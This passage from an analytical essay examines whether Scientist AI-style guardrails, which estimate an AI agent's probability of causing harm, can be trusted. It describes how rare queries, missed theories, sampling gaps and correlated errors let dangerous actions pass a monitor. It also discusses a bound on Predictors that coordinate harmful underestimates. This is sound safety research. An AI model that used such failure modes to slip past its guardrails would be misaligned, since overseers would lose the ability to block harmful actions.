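The answers in the middle column satisfy the product rule exactly, since 0.001 × 0.41 = 0.41 × 0.001. They fit a joint distribution in which burst pipes and wet ground are independent. The anchor loss favours the correct answer only slightly, because the network's log loss is 0.89 nats too high on the day of a burst, which adds only 0.0009 nats to the average day. In a record of 1,000 days, there is a 37% chance that no pipe bursts, in which case the data contain no sign of the mistake.

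In the last column, the network has learned the correct reverse conditional from another source. The product-rule residual is now −0.88, so a penalty on this query would reveal the contradiction. Training could remove the contradiction by raising P(wet given burst) to 0.98 or by lowering P(burst given wet) to 0.001. Only the first change brings the answers closer to the truth, but the penalty doesn't favour it over the second.

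A known likelihood would resolve this, because it would fix P(wet given burst) at 1. This is why the tests on posteriors are more encouraging than the test on molecules. But researchers seldom have a formula they trust for the probability of a rare disaster.

### Estimating the probability of harm

Some AI safety proposals rely on such probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

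The guardrail's query is a conditional probability, P(harm given this action in this situation), and is likely to be rare because serious disasters are uncommon in any training data and a capable agent may propose actions nobody has tried before.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the network's other answers imply a probability of harm of 0.1. A direct estimate that is too low by a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, would let the action through. With ε² = 0.0001, the bound rules out a typical residual of that size only if queries of this kind make up at least one in 53,000 of the penalized queries. If training devoted as little as 1% of its penalized queries to them and reached the same overall average, the typical residual could be at most 0.1 nats, or about 10%. But this wouldn't protect equally against every kind of harm. If queries about one danger made up only a ten-thousandth of the harm queries,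 the bound for them would be back at 10 nats.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a conditional probability is undefined if its premise has probability zero, so the system might reject queries whose premises have a probability close to zero. Rejection is safe for a guardrail, provided the agent then does nothing. But the system has to estimate a premise's probability before it can reject the query, and that estimate also concerns a rare event. A strict rule would also block many harmless actions just because they are new.

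Rare explanations matter as well as rare actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a guardrail that is uncertain which theory of the world is true. The probability of harm is then an average over theories, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data:

P(harm given action) = Σ over theories of P(theory given data) × P(harm given action, theory).

Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.02 and predicts harm with certainty, while all the others predict no harm. The correct probability of harm is 0.02, which exceeds the threshold of 0.01. If the network assigns this theory no probability, just as it can miss one peak of a two-peaked posterior, it will estimate the probability of harm as zero. The paper mentions that the simplest approximation keeps only the most probable theory, which would also give an estimate of zero here.

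### LawZero's safety argument

LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, published a more formal account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a network called the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Training would remove inconsistencies between its probabilities and a fixed dataset, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. The paper sets out requirements and proofs for such a system but doesn't test a trained one, so the amount of incoherence that would remain is unknown.

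Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a single forward pass can be incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so they allow a slower method. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as possible causes or steps in an argument. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of the answer given that statement, then averages over several samples. This approximates the sum rule at query time.

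The slower method helps only if the samples include the relevant danger. If the one dangerous mechanism has a probability of 0.02 and the Explainer draws ten mechanisms in proportion to their probabilities, it misses the dangerous one 82% of the time. An Explainer that searched for dangerous mechanisms could do better if the average corrected for how often it proposed them, but it would still have to represent such a mechanism as possible.

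The paper's main safety result concerns a different failure, in which training produces a Predictor whose answers lead to serious harm despite the guardrail. It has the form

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some networks over others. C is a limit on how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require either a coordinated pattern of underestimates across many queries or extremely large underestimates. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences.

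This argument does not cover most of the errors discussed here. The paper's scope excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also excludes the corrections that the paper's accuracy results need when computation is finite. According to those results, enough computation makes it vanishingly unlikely to encounter a query on which the Predictor is confident but the correct posterior is not. This guarantee depends on which queries the Predictor receives, so it offers less assurance for a guardrail that an agent keeps consulting about unusual actions.

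The boundary between coordinated and uncoordinated errors may also be less clear than it sounds. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 approvals, and the guardrail wrongly grants each one with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 wrong approvals is 10⁻⁴⁰. If a single gap in the training data causes all 20, the chance could be as high as 0.01, even without a hidden goal.

The experiments give some reason to expect shared errors. The network in the normal model failed on all the observations beyond a certain distance, and the marginal network's errors on longer passages were largely a common shift. Neither experiment involved a guardrail, and the shift might make a system too cautious instead of too permissive. C in the paper's bound would have to account for any such accidental pattern that training makes more common. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect C to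 be small, but measuring it would require trained Predictors and a way to recognize the dangerous ones.

A guardrail could also check each query for contradictions as it arrives. It could estimate the probability of harm both directly and through intermediate statements, and block the action if either estimate exceeded the threshold. In the example with a direct estimate of 0.01 and an implied probability of 0.1, this check would stop the action even if training had never penalized a similar query. It would not stop a dangerous action if both estimates were too low.
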